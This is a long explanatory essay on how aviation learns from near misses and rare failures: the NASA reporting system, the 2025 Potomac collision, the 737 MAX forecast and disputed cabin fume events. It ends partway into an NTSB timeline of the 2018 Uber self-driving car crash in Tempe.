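Fatal airliner crashes are now too rare for the industry to learn most of what it needs to know from them. At the 2024 rate of about one in 5.8 million flights, an airline making 1,000 flights a day would have one about every 16 years. Crews who survive a failure can add a lot by describing it, as Eastwind 517's did, and the United States has collected such accounts on a large scale since 1976. The reporting system grew out of a crash in which the crew made an error that another airline's crew had made and survived six weeks earlier.

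### TWA 514: a warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was approaching Dulles airport, west of Washington, in cloud. It was at 7,000 feet and 44 miles out when a controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 without giving an altitude. The crew's chart showed 1,800 feet for the final stage of the approach. According to AOPA, an association of US aircraft owners and pilots, the crew assumed that clearance under radar control let them descend to that height immediately. They descended and hit a mountain 25 nautical miles from the airport. All 92 people on board died.

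According to the accident findings, which the FAA has posted, the captain noticed a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet on the chart for a nearby segment of the approach, but decided that it did not apply because the aircraft was not on that segment. Another crew questioned a similar clearance, and the controller gave them further instructions. The NTSB's *Trans World Airlines, Inc. Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974* (1975) gives the probable cause as the crew's decision to descend too early. It attributes that decision to unclear air traffic control procedures, which had left pilots and controllers with different ideas of who was responsible for keeping the aircraft clear of high ground.

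In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach, narrowly missed the mountain and landed safely. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that United warned its own pilots, but that no system existed for warning other airlines. United had therefore understood the failure without a crash, but the lesson did not reach the crew who needed it.

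### How a confidential report works

The FAA set up a reporting programme in May 1975. The following April it handed the work to NASA, which cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". NASA runs the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the FAA still pays for most of it.

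Anyone involved in flying can file a report, online or on a postage-free form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, staff stamp the report with the date, and two analysts read it within five working days to look for urgent hazards and decide whether it needs fuller study. The analysts, mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, combine reports of the same event into one record. They may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail, which is possible only because the report still carries the reporter's name at this stage.

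The reporter's name and address are on a strip at the top of the form. Staff return the strip as proof of filing and erase their own copy of what was on it. They also remove anything else in the account that could identify someone. They put the edited account in a public database and destroy the original, so NASA has no name to disclose.

If a report describes a current hazard, NASA alerts whoever can correct it but cannot order a change. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles, the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. NASA also publishes excerpts in a monthly newsletter and studies groups of reports for patterns. It credits the reporting system with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from non-essential conversation during critical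 stages of flight. Railways and hospitals have since set up similar systems, and some researchers propose them for AI.

The reporter also gets some protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the breach was inadvertent and the reporter filed within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, cases that show a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. It therefore rewards people for reporting honest mistakes like the United crew's.

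The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and an average of 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Analysts cannot study every report in depth. An older article by InvestigateWest, a non-profit newsroom, reported that staff fully processed only 20 per cent of reports, though that share may have changed since. In the same article, the system's director at the time said that funding had been flat since 1997.

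### Why reports cannot give a rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = flights × hazardous events per flight × share of those events that someone reports.

Airlines record the number of flights, but nobody knows what share of events people report. A rise in reports could therefore mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to report. The number of reports received each month has grown about 22-fold since the 1970s, while the accident rate has fallen. Part of the growth comes from online forms and from airlines that forward reports from their own programmes. In 2020 reports fell by 39 per cent, mainly because the pandemic grounded so many flights.

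Some groups also report far more than others. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports in February 2026, while air traffic controllers filed 266. Pilots outnumber controllers, and a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude has a reason to file a report, to protect their licence. Some close calls go unreported because the pilot never saw the other aircraft. Still, one good report can prove that a hazard exists, and TWA's pilots needed only that warning in 1974.

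Airlines can use flight data to calculate how often certain events occur. In flight-data monitoring, an airline copies data from ordinary flights, often from a second recorder that mechanics can easily reach. Software then searches for moments when a quantity passed a set limit, such as a very fast approach, a hard landing or a collision alert. Because the data cover nearly every flight, the airline can divide the number of events by the number of flights to get a rate, then check whether new training has changed it. Airlines usually let only a few trusted people link a flight to its crew, for the same reason that NASA destroys names. The data show what the aircraft did but seldom why, so analysts still need pilots' accounts. The software also finds only the kinds of events it has been set to look for.

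### The collision over the Potomac

Reports and monitoring together should reveal a hazard before it kills anyone. Washington had plenty of both before 29 January 2025. That evening American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet from Wichita with 64 people on board, was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter flying south along the Potomac River with a crew of three. The collision happened about 278 feet above the river, half a mile from the airport, and killed all 67 people.

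The fullest account is *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chairwoman's testimony to Congress, which includes the board's analysis. The jet was approaching runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to use runway 33 instead, which meant crossing the helicopter's path. Two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The Army instructor replied that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes a pilot responsible for avoiding another aircraft by eye. The jet was one of five airliners approaching in the dark, each visible as a point of light. The board concluded that the instructor had probably identified the wrong one.

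Several other defences failed in the same two minutes:

- Poor radio reception hid the word "circling", which would have told the crew that the jet was not flying straight in.
- Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button and blocked most of the instruction to "pass behind" the jet.
- One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although enough staff were present to split the work.
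- The jet's collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic" about 19 seconds before impact, but its design stops it from telling pilots to climb or descend when the aircraft is landing and below 900 feet.

The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path along the east bank with a ceiling of 200 feet in that area. A helicopter at the ceiling above the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a jet descending normally to runway 33, and closer if it flew further out over the river. Army and civil standards both let a helicopter pilot stray 100 feet from the intended altitude, and permitted altimeter errors could add up to more than 100 feet, so either could exceed the gap. The crew's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so they would have believed they were under the ceiling. The FAA had never designed the routes to keep helicopters and airliners apart, but three pilots from the Army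 battalion told investigators they had assumed the published altitudes did so.

### Fifteen thousand close encounters

The collision followed years of close encounters in the same airspace. The total and the 85 closest encounters in the FAA's proximity data come from Flying's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair*. The other counts below come from Homendy.

| Source of the count | What counted as close | Period | Number |
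|---|---|---|---|
| FAA proximity data, airliners and helicopters | Within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | More than 15,000 |
| Same data | Within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| FAA radar data, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | 1,000 feet or less | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 |
| Same data | 500 feet or less | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
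| Cockpit alerts telling pilots to climb or descend | Set by the alerting system, any aircraft | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
| Pilots' reports to airline programmes | The pilot thought it was a close call | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |

The NTSB compared the first two counts with about 944,000 airliner take-offs and landings. On average, there was one close encounter for about every 60 of these movements and one very close encounter for every 11,000. Pilots filed about 18 reports a year, while the proximity data showed roughly 4,700 close encounters a year. Many of these encounters involved two crews who could see each other and were following the rules, so the gap does not necessarily mean that pilots failed to report thousands of near misses. But their reports alone would not have shown how often aircraft came close to each other.

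The FAA had all of this data but had used little of it to look for danger. Its software automatically flagged 874 events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, a period that extends past the collision. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls. The reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Visual separation has no minimum distance, so a helicopter could pass very close to an airliner without breaking a rule.

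Controllers had recognised the problem much earlier. In May 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided near the site of the 2025 accident. Controllers then formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that stretch of Route 4. The group repeated the proposal in later years, but members recalled senior managers giving little explanation of why nothing happened. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term only for places on the ground. FAA rules required a yearly review of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not show the NTSB any record of the reviews.

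In 2023 the regional radar centre that feeds traffic to the airport asked for a lower hourly limit on arrivals. The centre's manager told investigators that the request went no higher because it was "too political". The airport tower and the radar centre had agreed to keep arriving aircraft four miles apart, but the gap was smaller about 40 per cent of the time. To make room for departures, controllers would ask some arriving crews to switch to runway 33, as they did with Flight 5342. Because the limit was not lowered, the pressure to make room remained, and it helped bring the jet over Route 4.

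The Army knew less than the FAA because it did not monitor flight data from its helicopters. NTSB investigators later found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at some point, and military aircraft made up most of the helicopter traffic. Pilots in the brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. They told investigators that they felt able to raise concerns, so fear of punishment does not seem to explain the lack of reports.

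### What the board found, and what has changed

On 27 January 2026 the NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) describes long-standing failures in airspace design and in how both organisations managed risk. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach. It also names the FAA's failure to review its data or act on earlier recommendations, and its heavy reliance on visual separation to keep traffic moving.

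Several of the formal recommendations in the NTSB's letters (2026) would improve detection. The board asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of them, and tell everyone involved in such an event while the data still exist. Helicopter operators often never learned that their aircraft had set off an alert in an airliner. The board asked the Army to start flight-data monitoring and to find out why its pilots file so few reports. It also asked the FAA to reconsider the arrival limit and to require ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn the pilots. In a simulation, such a system would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact.

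The FAA made its quickest changes after the deaths. It restricted helicopters near the airport immediately, and on 14 March 2025, three days after an urgent NTSB recommendation, it removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from the charts. It also cut arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then raised the limit to 30 in January 2026 after a safety assessment and an increase in tower staff. In May it said it had stopped using visual separation between helicopters and airliners near busy airports. These figures come from *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026), published by UA.News, a Ukrainian site relaying the trade publication AeroTime. The article also reports that a review for Congress by the US National Academies, released on 18 November 2026, found that some of the weaknesses persisted.

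Other changes have stalled. In September 2026 the NTSB judged the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*, Reuters). The FAA had not said whether it would require ADS-B In. A longer French version of the story, *Selon le NTSB américain, un tiers des réponses de la FAA* (Shepardson, 2026), adds that the FAA's administrator believed he could act without Congress but would prefer its guidance. The Senate had passed one bill unanimously in December 2025, but in the House it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. The House passed a rival bill in April 2026 by 396 votes to 10. In July, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the NTSB was urging the two chambers to reconcile their bills.

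Even with better data, investigators have to decide what counts as too close. Airways, an aviation magazine, examined the NTSB's report on a later event near the airport involving a regional jet and Marine One, the president's helicopter. The board put its findings under the heading "Loss of Standard Separation", but the estimated distance met the minimum. The rule requires either 1.5 nautical miles sideways or 500 feet vertically, and the aircraft were far enough apart vertically. The board was still checking the figures.

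### The 737 MAX: a forecast of more crashes

Before the Washington collision, nobody at the FAA had calculated how likely one was. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, FAA engineers did forecast the risk of another crash, and a second aircraft crashed about three months after that forecast.

The MAX had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air MAX flying to Jakarta. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew cut electrical power to the tail mechanism and landed. The captain's entry in the maintenance log left out both the continuous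 stall warning and the step that had saved them. The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft as Flight 610, encountered the same fault and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. As with TWA 514, one crew had survived a failure and the next had not learned enough about it, though this time both crews worked for the same airline.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond. In early December its engineers estimated that, without a fix, the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. They assumed that the fleet would grow to about 4,800 aircraft and that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. A US House committee published the analysis a year later. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, treating the new instructions as sufficient.

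On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its pilots cut power to the tail mechanism, as the instructions required, but could not turn it back by hand at that speed. They apparently restored the power, and the software pushed the nose down again. Other countries grounded the MAX over the next few days, and the United States followed on 13 March. The FAA let it return in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and to act only once for each faulty reading.

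The forecast was probably too low. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft, each flying for 30 to 45 years, works out to about one crash for every 10,000 to 14,000 aircraft-years. Only a few hundred MAXs were in service between the two crashes, so at that rate the chance of a second crash in those months was about one in a hundred. The FAA may have been very unlucky, but more likely the assumption about the crews was wrong. Even the forecast it had was alarming enough to justify grounding the aircraft at once, so the FAA's main failure was accepting that much risk while it waited for Boeing.

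### Do near misses predict disasters?

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations can learn about events that rarely or never happen. They suggested treating history as one sample from the range of things that could have happened. The United flight that cleared the mountain and the TWA flight that hit it may have differed mainly by luck, so people can learn more about that range from near misses than from the few crashes. Organisations can also learn more from a single event by examining it in more detail and from more points of view, as the Comet investigators did.

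The same article identifies the weakness of this approach, which is that an avoided collision is evidence both that collisions can happen and that pilots avoid them. People in Washington seem to have drawn the second conclusion. Each time a helicopter crew reported an airliner in sight and passed it safely, controllers had more reason to trust the arrangement. The NTSB calls this the normalisation of deviance, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined in her study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. It means that people gradually accept departures from a standard because nothing bad has followed.

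René Amalberti, a French specialist in human factors, raises a more basic objection in *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001). He argues that minor events stop predicting disasters once a system has fewer than about one accident per 100,000 or even a million uses. In a less safe system, accidents and incidents tend to have the same causes, so removing common faults prevents disasters. A very safe system has already dealt with those faults, and its remaining accidents come from unusual combinations of small events that didn't seem serious beforehand. Collecting more reports then adds a lot of data but does little to help predict accidents. If managers respond with a new rule for each minor event, they make the system more complicated, and operators who never encounter small errors may lose practice in catching them.

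One statistical comparison supports him. *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, 2000) compared US airlines' rates of non-fatal events in the 1990s with their passengers' risk of death. Airlines with more minor events had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of death. Fatal crashes were so rare that chance could explain the pattern, and airlines that report conscientiously will also seem to have more incidents. Still, anyone who ranks airlines by incident counts has to explain this result.

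The Potomac collision fits part of Amalberti's account. Nobody could have predicted that two radio messages would lose their key words on a night when the altimeter read low and one controller was doing two jobs. But the danger was there every day, because the helicopter route passed 75 feet below a landing path. Controllers had been proposing to move the route since the near miss of 2013, and moving it would have prevented this collision without anyone foreseeing how it would happen. The United crew's escape likewise showed how crews could misread a specific approach. In both cases the useful information was where the danger was and what caused it, which a count of incidents leaves out.

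The close encounters could have supported a rough forecast. A jet and a helicopter of these sizes collide if their centres pass within about 65 feet of each other sideways and 20 feet vertically. If the 85 closest encounters were spread evenly across their window of 1,500 feet sideways by 200 feet vertically, about one in 230 such encounters would be a collision. With 85 encounters every 39 months, that means about one collision every nine years. The true rate would be lower if pilots usually swerve in the last few seconds, and higher if both crews sometimes fail to see each other at all, as happened in 2025. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even one collision every 90 years at a single airport would have been a strong reason to move the route.

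Hindsight makes all these warnings look clearer than they were. Other airports also have close encounters, and most of them will never have a collision. Researchers have estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of the automatic conflict alerts controllers receive are a nuisance. A fair test of whether Washington's danger stood out before the crash would compare its figures with those of every other busy airport. The board could not easily do this because the FAA had no standard measure of when two aircraft are too close.

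## Fumes in aircraft cabins: a disputed harm that leaves no wreckage

The FAA had no standard for when two aircraft near Washington were too close, but radar had recorded the distances. When fumes enter an airliner's cabin, usually nobody measures anything. On 24 September 2026, the crew of a Hawaiian Airlines Airbus A330 noticed an odd smell on a flight from Los Angeles to Honolulu. McGreal (2026) reported in *Probe underway as 7 flight attendants sickened by baffling odor* that seven flight attendants fell ill. Medical staff checked them for nausea and headaches and let them go. None of the 252 passengers needed care, according to the Romanian news report *Miros misterios într-un avion spre Hawaii* (Click.ro), and the source of the smell was still unknown.

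The same industry and regulators that learned from the Comet and 737 crashes also deal with cabin fumes, so any difference in how well they have learned probably comes from the kind of harm.

### How oil gets into the air

Most jet airliners supply their cabins with bleed air, air drawn from the engines' compressors upstream of where the fuel burns. This air is very hot, so it passes through coolers and air-conditioning units before mixing with roughly the same amount of recirculated air. When the main engines are off, a small turbine in the tail, the auxiliary power unit, can supply the air instead. The main exception is the Boeing 787, whose electric compressors take air straight from outside.

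Seals keep the engine's lubricating oil away from the compressed air. If a seal wears or fails, oil can leak into the hot air, vaporise and travel to the cabin. Most US airliners have very fine filters, but these remove particles from recirculated air, so they do not stop oil vapour on its way in. The auxiliary power unit can also suck in oil that has leaked outside it. A very small amount of oil can cause a noticeable smell, according to an Airbus text reproduced in AeroInside's *Airbus identifies Maintenance Procedures as cause of Contaminated Cabin Air*.

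Crews worry most about organophosphates, a family of chemicals that includes some pesticides and nerve agents. Many engine oils contain one called tricresyl phosphate, which reduces wear. One form of it, tri-ortho-cresyl phosphate, can damage nerves and cause paralysis. Overheated oil can also give off carbon monoxide and irritants such as formaldehyde.

### From 12 events per million flights to 15,000

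The FAA does not define a fume event, but it requires airlines to file a service difficulty report whenever smoke, vapour or a noxious odour enters the cockpit or cabin. *Cabin Air Quality* cites the agency's own 2015 review, which put the rate of cabin air quality events below 33 per million departures.

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal published a much higher figure, after its reporters used machine learning to sort more than a million service difficulty reports. According to their summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Toxic Fumes Are Leaking Into Airplanes*, the rate at the biggest US airlines rose from 12 per million departures in 2014 to 108 in 2024. The reporters left out odours from other sources, such as burning muffins or overheated electronics, which made up most of the odours in the reports, as the newspaper explained in an article carried by To Vima. Internal data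 from IATA put the rate at about 800 per million, according to Jalopnik's *Toxic Fume Leaks On Planes Making Both Passengers And Crew Horribly Sick*. A medical case report, *Prolonged Disability following Re-Exposure after Complete Recovery from Aerotoxic Syndrome*, cites estimates from one flight in 2,000 to one in 66.

| Estimate | Events per million flights | Roughly one flight in |
|---|---|---|
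| Journal's analysis, 2014 | 12 | 83,000 |
| FAA's 2015 review | Fewer than 33 | More than 30,000 |
| Journal's analysis, 2024 | 108 | 9,300 |
| Lower estimate in the case report | 500 | 2,000 |
| IATA's internal data | 800 | 1,250 |
| Upper estimate in the case report | 15,000 | 66 |

The highest estimate is more than a thousand times the lowest. Estimates differ partly because they count different things, and a faint smell of oil is much more common than a leak that a mechanic confirms. Differences in who reports also contribute, which is also why NASA's confidential reports can't be used to calculate a rate.

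The FAA told the Journal that a change in reporting guidance explained part of the rise, but TravelPulse's *Toxic Fumes Are Leaking Into Airline Cabins More Often* notes that the change came only in November 2024. If the rate had stayed at 12 events per million flights until then, airlines would have had to report about 590 per million in the last two months of the year to bring the 2024 average to 108. The guidance can account for only a small part of the increase, although crews may also have become more willing to report over the decade.

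By 2024, fume reports were more than seven times as frequent on the Airbus A320 family as on the Boeing 737 at the largest US airlines. Airlines that fly both types file under the same rules, so differences in reporting are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The A320 family therefore probably leaks more, but the counts don't show how much anyone inhaled or whether it did lasting damage.

### What crews and some researchers describe

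People who fall ill after a fume event typically report headaches, nausea and irritated eyes or lungs within 48 hours. Some describe poor memory, tremor, fatigue and difficulty concentrating that last for months or years. In 2000 researchers named this pattern "aerotoxic syndrome", but it is not an established diagnosis. A doctor who treats exposed crew told CBS News that he most often saw "general nervous system problems".

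The case report describes a 42-year-old pilot who became too ill to fly after breathing cabin fumes, apparently recovered fully, then fell ill again after a second exposure. Doctors judged him unfit to return to flying airliners. Symptoms that clear up and return with renewed exposure are better evidence of a cause than a single illness. But the pilot presumably knew he had been near fumes both times, so expecting to get ill could also have brought the symptoms back.

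Other researchers make broader claims. Burdon, Budnik and colleagues (2023), in *Health consequences of exposure to aircraft contaminated air and fume events*, reviewed the evidence and proposed a medical protocol for examining exposed crew and passengers. Ramsden (2025), in *Aerotoxic Syndrome*, infers from a large Dutch passenger survey that up to half of all flights may make someone feel unwell, and that up to half the population may be susceptible to poisoning by the contaminants. The first figure is weak evidence for the second, because people often feel unwell after flying due to dry air, lost sleep or jet lag, and a survey of symptoms cannot separate those causes from oil fumes.

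The disagreement has also reached courts and tribunals. A flight attendant sued Airbus in February 2025 over an event in Arizona the previous January, according to Lenta.ru's *Стюардесса вдохнула токсины в самолете Airbus и заработала психическое расстройство* (2026). A smell entered the cabin minutes after the crew started the auxiliary power unit during boarding, and she says she has had chronic headaches and panic attacks since. The Irish Times' *‘I thought I was going to die’* (2026) reported that a former Aer Lingus captain took his case to an Irish employment tribunal in September 2026. He claims that a flight left him with a brain injury and that the airline sacked him for blowing the whistle about fumes. If crews believe that he was sacked for this, some will be slower to report fumes, whatever the tribunal decides.

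### What the official studies measured

The UK government has asked its Committee on Toxicity, a panel of independent scientists, about cabin air three times. In 2007 the committee could not conclude that cabin air caused illness, but it thought a link between illness and some incidents was plausible. By 2013, after four government-funded studies, it considered a toxic cause unlikely. It suggested that some of the illness might be a nocebo effect, in which people develop real symptoms because they expect to be harmed.

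The third review, the Committee on Toxicity's *Statement on Aircraft Cabin Air Quality* (2024), contains the most detailed figures. The highest carbon monoxide reading on UK and EU flights was 4.8 parts per million. The limit for aircraft is 50, and ill effects begin at around 70. In one risk assessment, exposure to tri-ortho-cresyl phosphate was 2,500 times lower than the tolerable intake, a limit some committee members considered too cautious.

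The committee also looked at volatile organic compounds, chemicals that evaporate easily. Of 43 it compared, six had a higher average concentration in aircraft than in other vehicles or workplaces. For each of the six it divided the highest average by the level expected to do no harm, then added the results to get a hazard index:

hazard index = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + C₆/L₆,

where C is the concentration and L the no-harm level. A total below 1 suggests that even the mixture is safe. The total was 0.0061, so all six concentrations could rise about 160-fold before it reached 1. The margin is reassuring, but the committee chose these six because they were higher in aircraft than elsewhere, and that makes them a poor guide to what an oil leak releases.

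Nearly all the readings came from normal flights. The committee noted a "dearth of information" on levels after fume events and said that real-time monitoring could help. It did not investigate what was making crews ill. In March 2026, when a member of Parliament asked about repeated exposure to contaminated cabin air, the health minister cited the committee's statement in his reply (Parallel Parliament, *Air Pollution*, 2026). The statement supports a confident answer about ordinary cabin air but a much weaker one about the contaminated air the member asked about.

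The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ran into the same difficulty. For its main study, researchers took samples on 69 flights between July 2015 and June 2016, according to Business Jet Interiors International. Sixty-one were on aircraft that use bleed air, and eight were on 787s, which do not use it for cabin air and so served as a control. EASA reported that the air was at least as good as in offices, schools and homes. According to Thomson's (2017) summary, the researchers found traces of tricresyl phosphate on the 787 too, probably from plastics, textiles and circuit boards. A trace of it in a cabin therefore does not prove an oil leak.

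A sample of 61 flights is too small to catch rare events reliably. At the Journal's 2024 rate, the chance that it would include at least one fume event is about 0.7 per cent, and at IATA's rate about 5 per cent. The chance is better than even only at the highest estimate, one flight in 66.

In a second EASA study, researchers heated engine oil in a laboratory and examined the vapours. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they found that concentrations would usually be too low to affect nerve function. They also wrote that nobody could say whether working conditions caused the complaints "until the complete set of potential chemical exposures is known".

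The Committee on Toxicity and *Xenobiotic Hazards in Aircraft Cabin Air*, a review that takes crews' illness seriously, agree that the illness does not match the nerve damage that tricresyl phosphate is known to cause. The committee counts the mismatch as evidence against poisoning, while the review concludes that earlier researchers were looking for the wrong kind of poisoning. The review mocks a 2004 British report whose calculation from chicken data implied that a man could swallow seven tonnes of burnt oil a day for 74 days without harm. The effects of swallowing oil are also a poor guide to the effects of breathing it in.

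### Why the loop stalls

Mechanics can often trace a leak. AeroInside's *Lingus A320 at Madrid and Dublin on Apr 24th 2024* reports that they found oil in the inlet of an Aer Lingus A320's auxiliary power unit two days after a chemical smell on board. Tracing an illness to fumes is much harder, because headaches and fatigue are common in people who never fly, and crews also live with night shifts, jet lag, dry air and radiation. A crew member whose symptoms develop over weeks may have worked dozens of flights in that time. As with some deaths linked to chatbots, people can agree that someone was harmed and still disagree about the cause.

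Doctors also lack a case definition, a list of signs for deciding who has the illness. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether it is more common among crews than among other shift workers. Under Annex 13, a serious injury can make an event an accident, but an illness generally counts as a serious injury only if it puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours, starting within seven days. The seven flight attendants in Honolulu went home, so their illness did not meet this threshold, and a slow decline in memory would not either.

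The lack of exposure records is a bigger obstacle. Flight recorder rules do not require airliners to record chemicals in the cabin air. In slides for a European workshop, Anderson (2023), speaking for crew unions, complained of aircraft without sensors, few filters and no standard way to report. Part of the reason is technical. Investigators have not agreed which chemical best reveals an oil leak, many candidates also have harmless sources, and a false alarm at altitude could lead pilots to divert unnecessarily. Engineering committees that the FAA belongs to are still writing standards for such measurements.

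Regulators have also been unwilling to require equipment for a harm that nobody has proved. EASA ended its work on a cabin air rule in 2012, citing the lack of a causal link. It later wrote, in a letter published by the GCAQE, a campaign group that includes crew unions, that it had found no concerns that would justify general design changes. This reasoning is circular, because without sensors nobody can collect the exposure data that could prove or disprove the link. An airline that fitted sensors voluntarily would pay for them and might create evidence against itself. The air from a fume event is gone within minutes, so investigators cannot search for it later as they did for the Comet wreckage.

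### Repairs and new laws

Engineers have made changes without waiting for agreement on the cause, as they did with the 737's rudder. Airbus found that most A320 cases involved fluid entering the auxiliary power unit through an inlet on the aircraft's belly. On the A321neo and A321XLR it is moving the inlet to the top of the rear fuselage, according to Aviación al Día. Delta began replacing the auxiliary power units on its A320-family jets in 2022 and has nearly finished, though new units do not stop leaks from the main engines. The Committee on Toxicity wants airlines to keep reducing fume events whether or not anyone establishes a causal link.

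A new oil could also make leaks harder to detect. Eastman, a chemical company, is introducing an oil for auxiliary power units with what it calls an "inoffensive odor profile", intended to reduce cabin odours and unplanned maintenance. The International Transport Workers' Federation objects in *Air crew have the right to breathe safe air at work* that less smell does not mean less exposure. Leaks are now detected mainly by crew smelling them, so a less smelly oil could lower the number of reports even if just as much of it leaked.

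Two US bills would go further. The US Senate's *Cabin Air Safety Act of 2026* would require airlines to install detectors that run continuously and show pilots the source of any contamination. It would also create a searchable public database of events and require an investigation whenever someone needs more than first aid. It defines an event by the "noticeable presence" of suspected fumes, which still depends heavily on smell, but it states that the absence of an alarm does not prove that nobody was exposed. PolicyRisk's *Cabin Air Safety Act of 2026* lists the bill only as introduced. The other bill, reintroduced in the House in August 2025, would phase out bleed air, according to Safety+Health's *Lawmakers call for better air quality on commercial airplanes*.

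### Measurements that would settle it

Several teams now create leaks on purpose. The FAA injected known quantities of oil and hydraulic fluid into a test engine in 2022 and into the air system of a Boeing 747 in 2023, and US Navy toxicologists helped assess the results. The German research organisation Fraunhofer (2025) described a 20-metre simulator that reproduces an engine's air supply, in which scientists heat oil to make worst-case fumes. Mayer and Schuchardt explain in *CAQ III* how they pipe these fumes to a mobile laboratory for toxicity tests. Such experiments can show the effects of a given dose, but they do not measure the dose crews receive.

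To capture fume events, researchers would need sensors on many ordinary flights. A hundred aircraft making four flights a day would complete about 146,000 flights a year, which would include about 16 fume events at the Journal's rate and about 117 at IATA's. The equipment would have to log carbon monoxide and fine particles continuously and store an air sample whenever the readings jumped.

Doctors would also need blood and urine samples from the crew within hours of a fume event, along with samples taken before they fell ill, because normal levels vary between people. German researchers have begun collecting samples after fume events in a study called FUSE II. It would also help to compare crews who mostly fly A320s with 737 crews at the same airline, since their schedules are similar but their rates of reported fumes differ sevenfold. The examiners should not know which aircraft each person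 flew.

These records could distinguish between the two main explanations. If fumes poison people, illness should increase with the measured dose, even on flights where nobody smelled anything. If people feel ill because they expect fumes to harm them, illness should occur when they notice a smell, even when the sensors show nothing unusual. Each explanation could be true for some people.

Congress has ordered a study by the US National Academies, which still listed the study's committee as "in formation" in June 2026. The committee will examine existing information on contaminants, causes and health effects, so it will face the same shortage of measurements from real fume events.

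## Counting AI failures: driverless cars and AI incident databases

Airliners carry no instruments that record fumes, so doctors and regulators argue over reports of smells. A driverless car, by contrast, records almost everything it senses and does, and its serious failures usually cause a collision. Aviation's methods should transfer more easily to driverless cars than to any other AI system. US investigators applied those methods in 2018, after a test car killed a pedestrian.

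### What the car in Tempe recorded

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software hit a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. An Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if needed. The NTSB, which investigates road crashes as well as air accidents, published the fullest account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators built a timeline from the car's logs, which recorded the output of its radar and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

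| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and next lane | None |
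| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
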